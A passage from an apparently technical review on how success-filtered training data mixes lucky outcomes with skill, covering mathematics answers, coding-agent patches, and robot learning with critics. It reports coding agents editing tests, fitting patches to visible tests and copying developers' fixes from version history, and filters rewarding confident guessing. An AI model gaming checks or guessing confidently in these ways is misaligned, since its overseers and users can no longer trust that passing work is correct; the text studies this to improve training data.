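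Mang and colleagues then gave each model 1,024 tries at every problem in the 2024 AIME. The first model found a correct answer with sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, and the second for 62.6%. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. The second model also did better when graded only on final answers.

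This supports checking the reasoning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing lucky solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote the marking schemes and graded the examples used to train the judge, so the second model benefited indirectly from Gemini's knowledge. Gemini also assessed whether the final solutions were sound. Mang and colleagues compared its assessments with human ones and found no bias towards their method.

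Other experiments suggest that developers discard too many wrong attempts. Deng and colleagues trained models on correct solutions, but placed one or more wrong attempts before many of them, with a short note marking the change of approach. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same questions and correct solutions did worse in every comparison. With 100,000 examples, adding the wrong attempts raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 51.4% for one model and from 56.2% to 59.1% for another. Varied mistakes helped more than repeated ones.

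In that experiment the wrong attempts came with a correction, so the model learned to recover from mistakes and not just to make them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, went further and used reasoning that had led to wrong answers without any such correction. Their aim was to shorten a model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy. They fine-tuned it on reasoning traces for 1,000 problems, and separately on only the 421 traces that had reached the right answer. They tested both versions on two mathematics competitions:

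| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| The 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that traces with wrong answers still teach useful habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking intermediate results. Their scores are weak evidence for this. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two and six problems. The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large as the filtered one, and the method adds the correct answer to the end of every trace, including those whose reasoning failed.

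The paper's main results, which average 16 tries per problem, make the comparison look even weaker. On what appears to be the same model, the full method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT, no better than the 33.3% on HMMT from the correct traces alone.

Fan and colleagues also noticed that filtering had removed many of the longest traces, which tended to come from the hardest problems. The correct-only model may therefore have done worse because its training data had too few hard problems, rather than too few wrong answers.

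None of these experiments shows what happens when a developer removes only the lucky solutions. Testing that would require training two models on equal numbers of correct answers to the same questions, one with the lucky solutions included and one without. The benefit from wrong answers doesn't resolve this question, because a model can learn from a mistake that the training data labels as one, and lucky solutions have no such label.

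### The tilt towards easy problems

The earlier figures from MetaMathQA showed a filter losing half of the hardest problems altogether. Rastogi and colleagues' records show how the tilt arises:

| Correct answers in four tries | Questions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 0 |
| 1 | 9,647 | 9,647 |
| 2 | 9,066 | 18,132 |
| 3 | 12,643 | 37,929 |
| 4 | 67,247 | 268,988 |

Questions that the model always got right supplied 80% of the correct solutions, and questions it got right once supplied 3%. Capping the data at one solution per question would reduce the share from these easy questions only to 68%, because there are so many of them. Rastogi and colleagues instead used a tenth of the solutions to the easy questions, which lowers their share to 29%. They saved the questions with no correct solution for later reinforcement learning.

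Deng and colleagues found a similar split with a different model and dataset. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%.

Correcting the filtered data's tilt toward easy questions can raise the share of lucky guesses again, because correct answers to hard questions are the most likely to be guesses. Suppose a training set has two four-option questions, one easy and one hard. The model reasons soundly on 90% of its attempts at the easy question and 2% at the hard one, and guesses the rest of the time. It attempts each question the same number of times, in batches of four.

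| Rule | Hard question's share of kept answers | Lucky share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | 22% | 23% |
| Keep the same number for each question | 50% | 48% |
| Keep a batch only if all four answers are correct | 0.7% | 3% |

Balancing the questions doubles the share of lucky answers. Requiring agreement removes most of the lucky answers, but also nearly all the hard material. Tencent's preference for questions on which the surviving answers agreed may also have removed hard material, though less of it.

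If questions are open-ended and a guess has a 0.1% chance of being correct, keeping the same number of demonstrations for each question means that only about 2% of those kept reached the right answer by luck. Keeping equal numbers per question, as in Tong and colleagues' training sets, is therefore much safer for open questions than for multiple choice.

### When a guess counts as a success

A guess that matches the answer key is a success under the training criterion, and Russo's guarantee covers it like any other success. If the model only had to pass a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes, its developers would want it to guess.

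Outcome-based filtering can favour guessing over reasoning when guessing works better on the training task, even if reasoning works better on the real one. Suppose a model can answer five-option questions in two ways. It can pick the option closest in meaning to the question, which works 30% of the time. Or it can try to reason carefully, which produces sound reasoning on only 5% of attempts and a random guess on the rest. Trying to reason succeeds 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% of the time, so the filter shifts the model towards the shortcut. The filter favours reasoning only if more than 12.5% of those attempts are sound. If the questions had no options, the shortcut would not work, and the filter would favour reasoning even at 5%.

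The difference also shows when there is no answer key. Yue and Qu drew 16 answers to each of 441 geometry problems. At least one answer was right for 69% of the problems, but a vote weighted by a trained verifier picked a right answer for only 38%. Going from 8 to 16 answers raised the first figure by nearly nine percentage points and left the second almost unchanged. When only one of the 16 answers was right, the vote picked it 5% of the time. A training filter would have kept that answer by checking it against the key, which a user doesn't have.

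People who need the argument as well as the answer will notice wrong reasoning sooner. Mang and colleagues gave a model rewarded for correct answers more tries at AIME problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising, but the share with at least one sound solution levelled off at around 64 tries.

Wrong reasoning behind right answers may be a much smaller problem when strong models answer open-ended questions. Only about 1% of the correct physics answers that Yeadon and colleagues examined rested on a failed argument, so filtering on answers alone would have kept mostly usable reasoning.

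### Confident guessing

Right-or-wrong grading also encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Admitting ignorance scores zero, while a guess scores more than zero on average, however unlikely it is to be right.

A success filter also teaches a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model faces 1,000 four-option questions that it can't solve. It answers "I don't know" to half of them and guesses on the rest, getting 125 right and 375 wrong. The filter keeps only the 125 correct guesses. A model trained to imitate them guesses on every question, so it gets 250 right and 750 wrong. Accuracy doubles, but so does the number of wrong answers given to people who might have preferred to hear that the model didn't know.

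*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the threshold is 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right then loses 2 points on average, so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

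That explains the incentive to guess, but not why a model would sound confident. If hedged and confident guesses match the answer key equally often, a filter keeps both at the same rate. The better evidence on confidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that training with right-or-wrong rewards made models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. When they also scored each model on how well its stated confidence matched the result, its confidence became more reliable and its accuracy didn't fall.

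## Code that passes its tests

Programming tasks rarely have a single right answer to check against, so developers of coding agents run the code instead. They keep an attempt if its final patch (the set of changes to a project's code) passes the project's tests, and train a model to imitate everything the agent did in that attempt. Passing a test suite by guesswork is much harder than guessing the answer to a four-option question. But tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and audits of passing patches have mostly found gaps in the tests rather than lucky guesses.

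### From bug reports to training data

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, describe an open pipeline that works as follows:

1. They collected more than 3,000 open-source Python projects and built runnable copies. For 18,409 tasks, they took a change that developers had once made, returned the project to its earlier state, and gave the agent the original report of the problem. For another 13,710, they put a new bug into working code, for example by deleting a condition or a loop, and had a model write the report.
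2. They ran each project's tests with and without the correct fix. In an average task, about 12 tests fail without the fix and pass with it, and another 60 pass either way. A patch has to make the 12 pass without breaking the 60.
3. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, attempted the tasks. It could read files, edit them and run commands, with up to 100 turns per attempt.
4. They ran the tests on the finished patches and kept the attempts that passed all of them, about 30% in a sample of 100 tasks. After they removed some 500 poor-quality passes, including ones in which the agent had changed the tests, 14,110 demonstrations remained.

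Smaller models then learned to imitate these attempts and about 4,000 failed ones that had found the right file. With some refinements to the training, a 32-billion-parameter model went from 23.2% to 52.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real Python problems.

The passing demonstrations are skewed towards easy tasks here too. Real repairs change 138 lines on average, compared with 19 for injected bugs, and they make up 57% of the tasks but 36% of the passing demonstrations.

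Other developers make several attempts at each task. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses 3 to 12. CoderForge-Preview, an open dataset that *SWE-Critix* (2026) draws on, contains 258,000 attempts at 51,000 problems, and 155,000 of those attempts passed. As with guessed answers, extra attempts give bad patches more chances to pass the tests.

### Three ways for a bad patch to pass

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others, although the code hasn't changed. Network access, computing resources and the versions of other software can all cause this, according to research cited in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026). Developers often can't tell whether a test is flaky by reading it. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) finds that the test's code may not contain the information they need, so they have to run it.

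*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a filter that runs each task's correct solution three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and looks for inconsistent results. The filter removed 166 tasks from SWE-Gym, mostly because their tests depended on things like time zones or the arbitrary order in which Python lists the items in a set.

Three runs can easily miss a flaky test. A test that wrongly fails a correct patch one time in ten will still pass it three times in a row 73% of the time. Running only the correct solution also misses the flakiness that matters most for demonstrations. Suppose a bug crashes a program on half of all runs. The correct fix passes every time, so the test looks reliable, but a patch that does nothing passes half the time. To catch this, developers would need to rerun the tests on the agent's patch. Requiring five passes in a row would cut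 the do-nothing patch's chance of being accepted to 3%.

A weak test misses the fault every time. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The correct patch first converts the password to text. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they would crash on a password stored as a number.

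An agent that sees the tests or their results can also fit its code to them by revising its patch until they pass. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review an experiment on 449 tasks in which the agents worked with machine-written tests and the researchers held back the benchmark's own tests. Of the first patches that passed the visible tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 failed the hidden tests.

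The models then revised their patches using the visible tests. Each gained 22 patches that passed those tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o. Most of the apparent progress was false, although some of the fixes were real. Some agents in Tao and colleagues' pipeline went further and edited the tests themselves.

The repetition test separates flaky tests from the other two causes:

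| Why the bad patch passed | Same tests, run again on the same patch | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flaky test | Sometimes fails | More runs |
| Weak test | Passes every time | Tests of other inputs, or a reviewer |
| Code fitted to the tests | Passes every time | Tests that the agent never saw |

Of the three, only a flaky pass is strictly luck, and it is probably the least harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning on code suffers little when up to 15% of verdicts are flipped at random, because the errors average out. A weak test's errors don't average out, because they recur on the same task and always favour wrong code. The same paper cites an audit of two public sets of training tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

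*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of random checking errors. If a checker passes a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and fails a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, the training signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With both rates at 10%, this factor is 0.8, which is why the judge with random errors in the 60/40 example narrowed the gap between the two actions from 20 points to 16. The formula assumes the same error rates for every kind of answer, but a weak test's error rates depend on the kind of answer.

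### What audits of passing patches find

Yu and colleagues ran the largest recent audit. They had GPT-5 write extra tests for the code around each fix in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. When the researchers ran the enlarged suites on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 patches (19.8%) failed.

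Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems by hand and found 53 with new tests that required incidental details of the original developer's solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the 53 problems still leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the patches. The researchers also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

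An earlier set of extra tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The measured error rate rose from 1% to 20% because the new tests were more thorough, so the true rate may be higher still. Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. On 150 problems from the more difficult SWE-Bench Pro, the new tests lowered agents' scores by 16 points on average, compared with 15 on SWE-bench Verified.

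These patches come from a benchmark, and the rate in training data could be higher or lower. As a rough illustration, suppose that 30% of training attempts pass, as in Tao and colleagues' sample, that a fifth of the passes are wrong, and that the tests reject no good patches. Out of 100 attempts, 24 are right and pass, 6 are wrong and pass, and 70 are wrong and fail. The filter is well worth using here because it raises the share of good patches from 24% to 80%. But on a task where only 2% of attempts are right, tests that pass the same fraction of wrong patches (6 in 76) would let through nearly four wrong patches for every right one, by the formula used earlier for lucky answers to multiple-choice questions.

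Human reviewers are stricter still. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that their projects had accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have merged between a third and a half of the passing AI patches, and only 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected the human patches, METR concludes that roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged.

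That isn't an error rate in the same sense as the 20%, because while some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, maintainers rejected many others for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Those style rejections still matter to a developer choosing demonstrations, since a model that imitates a patch copies its style too. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current agents may do better.

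Tests can also be too strict. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests reject working solutions. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not every acceptable solution. A filter that uses them discards good attempts and favours patches that happen to resemble the original. METR found little of this in SWE-bench Verified, where maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch on only 1 of 27 problems.

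OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* adds that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass, because they knew details that the tests required but the task description omitted. Such a pass depends on memory, like a recalled answer to a mathematics question, and rerunning the tests wouldn't reveal that.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) drew attention to the problem. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how hard it can be to judge whether a passing patch is correct. It compared 877 passing patches with the developers' own and found suspicious differences in behaviour in 260. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but they couldn't tell for the other 51.

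### Does the filter produce a better model?

The cleanest comparison comes from Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing attempts from SWE-smith, a public dataset, and trained copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model on different selections. They tested each version at least seven times on SWE-bench Verified, apart from the original model, whose score comes from an earlier paper:

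| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 passing attempts | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failing attempts | 28.5% |
| All 10,000 | 28.5% |
| All 10,000, without learning the harmful steps of the failing attempts | 32.2% |

The filter adds 2.4 points when the amount of data is equal, but training on only failures produced 90% of the improvement that training on successes did. The smaller model evidently had a lot to learn about finding files, using its tools and making edits, and an attempt can demonstrate all of that even if its patch doesn't work.

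For the last row, another model labelled each step of the failing attempts. The model being trained still saw the harmful steps, so it could learn to recover from them, but it wasn't trained to produce them. This version beat the passing attempts alone by 1.3 points, but it used twice as much data, so better selection may not explain the whole gain. A comparison using equal amounts of data supports the method more directly. With 5,000 failing attempts, the score rose from 28.5% to 29.7% when the model wasn't trained to produce the harmful steps.

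Most other studies compare a filtered set with the larger set it came from. The benchmarks differ from row to row, so only scores in the same row are comparable. *CLI-Universe* (2026) and *Terminal-Universe* (2026) train agents for command-line tasks and keep the attempts that pass a check. *Dockerless* (2026) uses a trained model to pick the best attempts at software repairs without running tests.

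| Study | Score with all attempts | Score with selected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *CLI-Universe* | 28.2 (10,000 attempts) | 33.4 (6,000) |
| *Terminal-Universe*, easier tasks | 56.0 (35,100) | 56.4 (25,400) |
| *Terminal-Universe*, harder tasks | 53.2 (7,100) | 55.4 (3,500) |
| *Dockerless* | 58.8 (16,000) | 60.6 (4,000) |

The selected set gives better results every time despite being smaller, but some of the gain may come from training on less data. *Dockerless* checks this by training on a random 4,000 of its 16,000 attempts. That random set scored 58.2, so on this benchmark the size of the dataset hardly mattered and the gain came from selection. On a second benchmark, with several programming languages, the random 4,000 scored 44.3 and the full set 41.3, so using less data helped even without selection. Selection then raised the score to 47.7. Without a random sample of the same size,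 nobody can tell how much of the five-point gain in *CLI-Universe* came from dropping failures and how much from training on less data.

Confirming small differences in scores also takes repeated training runs. *SERA*, from the Allen Institute for AI, found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points when the same experiment was repeated with different random seeds. Tao and colleagues gained 0.6 points, or three more problems solved out of 500, by removing their 500 poor-quality passes. They gained another 1.2 points by adding the failed attempts that had found the right file. Each result is weak evidence on its own, and the second also came with 28% more data.

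*SERA* goes furthest in questioning the filter. Its developers had a model make a change to a codebase, describe it, and then try to reproduce it from the description alone. They scored each attempt by the fraction of the original patch's lines it contained, and trained models on attempts above different cut-offs. With up to 7,400 attempts, requiring a complete match worked no better than accepting attempts with no matching lines.

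The paper concludes that strict verification is unnecessary at this scale. Its statistical test found no significant difference between four cut-offs, but the result was close to significant (p = 0.066) with only three training runs per cut-off. By the paper's measure of effect size, the cut-off accounted for about half of the variation in scores. So few runs could easily miss a real difference, though nothing in the paper's results suggests that stricter checking would do better.

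*SERA* checks a patch by comparing its lines with a reference patch, not by running tests. A correct patch may share no lines with the reference, and a patch that contains every reference line may add something that breaks the program. The experiment shows that requiring a close match to the reference adds little, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of requiring patches to pass tests. *SERA* suggests that checking may become necessary once a model has learned the basic skills that unchecked attempts can teach. The results on easier and harder tasks in *Terminal-Universe* fit that idea, although its scores have margins of two to three points.

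None of these comparisons removes only the wrong patches that passed. Yu and colleagues suggest using their stronger tests in training, which would be a way to make that comparison.

### Poor steps before a good patch

A bad attempt can end in a correct patch. Tao and colleagues found their agent searching a project's version history for the developers' own fix. Copying that fix passes every test, but training on the attempt teaches a model to look up the answer, so they deleted the relevant history before collecting their data. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) also points out that the usual filter can't distinguish a concise, well-reasoned solution from one that succeeds after redundant searching or accidental edits.

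Sahoo and colleagues tried to count such attempts. They compared 1,136 passing attempts by eight models with other successful attempts at the same problems, and scored each for how orderly and economical it was. They call the 122 with the lowest scores, or 10.7%, "Lucky Passes":

| Type of "Lucky Pass" | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Repeated tries until something worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 |
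| A short attempt that the agent never checked | 19 |
| A valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Few of these are clearly luck in the strict sense. The partial fixes passed because the tests were weak, and the unusual but valid approaches may be good demonstrations. The repeated tries are ambiguous, because an agent that can run tests on the job can also keep trying, and it might succeed just as often the next time. Repeating the whole attempt would show whether it does, but Sahoo and colleagues scored only finished records. They warn that repeated trying is risky where tests are expensive or an action can't be undone.

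The share ranged from 0.5% of passing attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% by GPT-4.1, so a developer can avoid many of these demonstrations by choosing a different model to produce the data.

On average, passing attempts seem to have a slightly smaller share of harmful steps than failing ones. The model that Slinko and colleagues used to label steps marked 4.1% of the steps in passing attempts as harmful, and 7.1% in failing ones. On a small set that people had also labelled, the model found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not. If its error rates were the same throughout, the true shares would be about twice as high.

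Removing wasted steps from successful attempts can improve the models trained on them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on shortened versions of successful attempts. The model solved 2.8 percentage points more problems than one trained on the raw versions, and generated 29% less text. But *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that keeping only successes can remove the failed installations and dead ends that would teach a model to diagnose problems and recover from them.

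Telling which messy steps are useful and which are harmful takes a good judge. When Slinko and colleagues also left out the steps marked as harmful in the passing attempts, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, lower than the score from the passing attempts with every mistake left in.

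## Estimating skill before copying

To copy good decisions rather than lucky outcomes, a developer needs to estimate what each decision was worth by averaging over luck before selecting what to copy. In the earlier choice between the gamble and the steady action, keeping the best of eight attempts led to gambling 90% of the time, and averaging first cut that to 19%. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control average over attempts with similar behaviour, and tree search averages over simulated games. Developers can also average over real repeats, a demonstrator's whole record, or the predictions of a network trained on many attempts.

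### Repeating the attempt

The simplest estimate comes from trying each action many times from the same situation. If two actions succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a standard test (5% significance, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials of each action. A developer who only has to pick one, and doesn't need proof, can manage with fewer.

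| Success rates | Trials of each action for the test | Trials of each to pick the better one 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 94 | 33 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 68 |
| 55% and 45% | 390 | 130 |
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 39,000 | 14,000 |

A computer can simulate the last row, Russo's bandit, in moments. On a robot, as *RL Token* (2026) points out, every attempt takes time and wears the hardware. One of Physical Intelligence's laundry tests allows 200 seconds to fold a garment. At that pace, 78,000 attempts would take a robot six months of running nonstop and would settle one choice in one situation.

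Repeated trials also measure an action's value only given how the agent acts afterward. More trials with the hesitant driver at the junction would never show how well pulling out works for a driver who always accelerates.

### Judging a demonstrator's whole record

When several people or programs supplied the data, a developer can select demonstrators instead of individual attempts, but success rates are unreliable for demonstrators with few attempts. A demonstrator with 3 successes in 3 attempts has a higher rate (100%) than one with 60 in 80 (75%), even though the second record is much better evidence of skill.

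Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each rate towards the group's average, and it pulls small records hardest. Suppose the developer starts from a Beta(5, 5) distribution, which describes a group that averages 50%, with about two thirds of its members between 35% and 65%. The estimate then works as if every demonstrator had five extra successes and five extra failures:

$$\text{estimated success rate} = \frac{\text{successes} + 5}{\text{attempts} + 10}$$

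This gives 8/13, or 0.62, for the perfect record and 65/90, or 0.72, for the longer one, so the ranking reverses. The first demonstrator's own results get 23% of the weight in the estimate and the second's get 89%. The same approach works with counts of near misses, which accumulate faster than crashes.

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when everyone has made the same number of attempts. It also doesn't correct for easy assignments, so a driver who only works quiet roads will still look skilled unless the developer compares drivers on similar routes.

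Choosing a demonstrator also means copying that person's bad habits. In the earlier example of two drivers in one dataset, a clone of only the better driver would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a clone of both drivers' successes. But the better driver's clone would always approach the junction too fast, and fixing that requires judging individual actions.

### Critics

A critic (a learned estimate of Q or V) can average over similar attempts, so nobody has to recreate a situation exactly.

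*Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov et al., 2020) trains a critic on the recorded data and uses it to decide which actions to imitate. For each recorded action, the method samples a few alternative actions from the current policy and averages their estimated values. It subtracts that average from the recorded action's estimated value to get the action's advantage. One version imitates only actions with a positive advantage. Another imitates every action, weighted by exp(advantage/β).

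They explain why this differs from using the recorded returns with a choice between two arms. The risky arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the safe arm always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the risky arm, so the average payoff is 0.63. With unlimited data, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Probability of the risky arm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Clone everything | 67% | 0.63 |
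| Keep pulls that paid more than 0.63 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Keep only the highest payoffs | 100% | 0.50 |
| Weight by exp((payoff − 0.63)/β) | at least 58% for any β | at most 0.67 |
| Keep actions with a positive advantage, using an exact critic | 0% | 0.90 |

An exact critic values the risky arm at 0.5, so its wins no longer count in its favour. But with the exponential version, the clone chooses the safe arm more often only if β is below about 0.58, because the risky arm is twice as common in the records.

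On all nine simulated movement tasks, the version that imitates only actions with positive advantages scored higher than cloning everything. The score for a walking robot rose from 417 to 936, but the score for a running humanoid rose only from 382 to 412. These simulators involve little chance, so the results show that a critic can pick out good actions from poor data, but not that it can separate skill from luck.

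Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, keep averaging and selecting apart in the mathematics itself. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which completed the most drives in the earlier NoCrash test, uses a lopsided average called an expectile. The expectile of a quantity x at level τ is the number m that minimises

$$\operatorname{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(x < m)|\,(x - m)^2\,\big]$$

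where **1** equals 1 when x is below m and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9, values above m count nine times as much as values below it, so m moves towards the maximum. The method then works in three steps:

1. It fits Q(s,a) to the ordinary average of the next reward plus the value of the next situation. This averages over chance.
2. It fits V(s) to a high expectile of Q over the recorded actions. This favours the better actions. The program alternates between these two steps.
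3. It clones the recorded actions with weights exp((Q − V)/β).

*PIQL* (2025) explains that taking the expectile only over actions keeps the environment's randomness out of the estimate. The gamble has a Q of 0 and the steady action has a Q of 5, so the expectile at τ = 0.9 is 4.5, just below the better action's value. Applied directly to the four possible returns (10, 6, 4 and −10), the same expectile would be 7.5, more than either action earns on average.

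A high expectile also changes how the actions rank at the junction. After the driver pulls out, accelerating is worth 0.9 and hesitating 0.1. At τ = 0.9 their expectile is 0.82, so pulling out ranks above waiting, which is worth 0.7. The success filter needed three rounds of new attempts to make pulling out the more common choice. But IQL ranks pulling out first only if τ is above 0.75, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) describes choosing τ from recorded data alone as a key difficulty, because the best setting often varies with the task and dataset.

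### Critics against filters on robots

RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's laundry and espresso robot, attaches a critic's verdict to every recorded action. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe the procedure:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A network learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very far from success.
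3. For each action, the program compares the prediction before it with the prediction a little later, allowing for the time that has passed. If the improvement is above a threshold, the action gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Corrections by people always get the positive label.
4. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot works, its prompt contains the positive label.

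In the junction example, this method would catch a mistake that a success filter keeps. In the successful attempt where the driver pulled out and accelerated, the estimated value went from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.9 and 1. With a threshold of zero, pulling out gets a negative label even though the attempt succeeded. However, the method doesn't remove all the luck. A change in value is the sum of the agent's advantage and nature's, so the label can still be positive if the leading car happens to accelerate just after the robot car moves too close.

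On a shirt-folding task, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number of shirts folded per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, where the collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97%. A policy trained on the same data with advantage-weighted regression also reached a reasonable success rate on an ordinary folding task but folded much more slowly. Amin and colleagues did not test cloning only the successful attempts, so these results don't show how much the labels add beyond plain filtering.

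*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using a critic to choose actions while the robot is working. An imitation policy proposes several actions, and the robot takes the one with the highest estimated value. On six simulated tasks, with 200 new attempts per round for 10 to 20 rounds, cloning the successes improved performance at first but often levelled off well below the critic method. Both methods were also tested on a real robot that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook, starting from five demonstrations. After three rounds of 30 attempts, the critic method had raised the success rate by 30%, while cloning the successes had not raised it.

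How a developer uses the critic matters as much as having one. When Dong and colleagues used their critic to weight the training examples, as advantage-weighted regression does, repeated rounds did not improve the policy on any of the six tasks.

The most precise test so far found almost no difference between the methods. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a simulated arm to move a chess king between named squares. They trained a policy on 1,000 demonstrations and collected 1,000 of its attempts, about a third of which succeeded. They then trained new policies on different selections of the data and tested each one in 1,000 trials.

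| Added to the demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% |
| Only the successful attempts | 32.9% |
| All attempts, labelled by a critic | 30.0% |
| All attempts, labelled by a critic that hadn't trained on them | 31.3% |
| All attempts, labelled by how they ended | 29.8% |

The margin of error is about 3 points for each score. Confirming that a difference between 30% and 33% is real would take about 3,800 trials of each policy. The labels had some effect, since the policy trained on outcome labels dropped from 30% to 24% success when given a negative label. But one round with 1,000 attempts evidently added little to what the policy had already learned from the demonstrations.

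Kripner and Straka left out two parts of RECAP that may matter: training with advantage labels on a large body of earlier robot data, and human corrections. An automatic coach that took over before likely failures helped on one set of test moves and hurt on another. Success-filtered cloning can also keep improving, as it did on a real robot over two rounds in *VLAW* (2026). The evidence for critics on robots therefore comes mainly from Dong and colleagues' repeated rounds, which gave each method many chances to build on its own progress.

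### Estimating luck as well as skill

Pan and Schölkopf built a learning method, Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation, on their luck-and-skill identity. It fits the starting value, the agent's advantages and nature's advantages together, so that they add up to the observed return in every attempt. The agent's advantages must average zero over the policy's actions in each situation, and nature's must average zero over the situations that could have followed.

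The second condition takes more work to meet, because a record contains only the situation that actually followed. Pan and Schölkopf therefore train another network to model the situations that could have followed instead. Once the method has learned how much a particular chance event is worth, it can subtract that amount from every attempt in which the event occurred.

The researchers tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, some random and some deterministic. They compared it with one method that left out the luck term, one that left out both the luck and skill terms, and Tree Backup, an older way of learning from attempts by a different policy. Each agent played 10 million frames, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 training runs.

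In the deterministic games, estimating luck made no difference, as the theory predicts. The methods with and without the luck term scored about the same as Tree Backup, and all three clearly beat the method with neither term. In the random games, the full method did best and the version without a luck term came second. Tree Backup was only slightly better than the method with neither term. This is good evidence that explicit luck estimates help when chance matters. But these agents kept collecting new attempts as they learned, so the experiment doesn't show how well the estimates would work for selecting demonstrations from a fixed dataset. The extra network also requires more computation and tuning.

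### Scoring individual steps

Written reasoning lets a developer check the steps directly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human verdicts on steps in mathematics solutions. A checker trained on those verdicts picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a checker trained on final answers.

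*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human annotators with repeated continuations. A model finishes the solution several times from the same step, and the share of right answers estimates the value at that point. A fall from one step to the next suggests a mistake. This method is unreliable with few continuations. If a bad step lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 40%, eight continuations before it and eight after will show no fall 28% of the time. With 100 of each, that happens about 0.2% of the time, but a 20-step solution then needs about 2,000 continuations.

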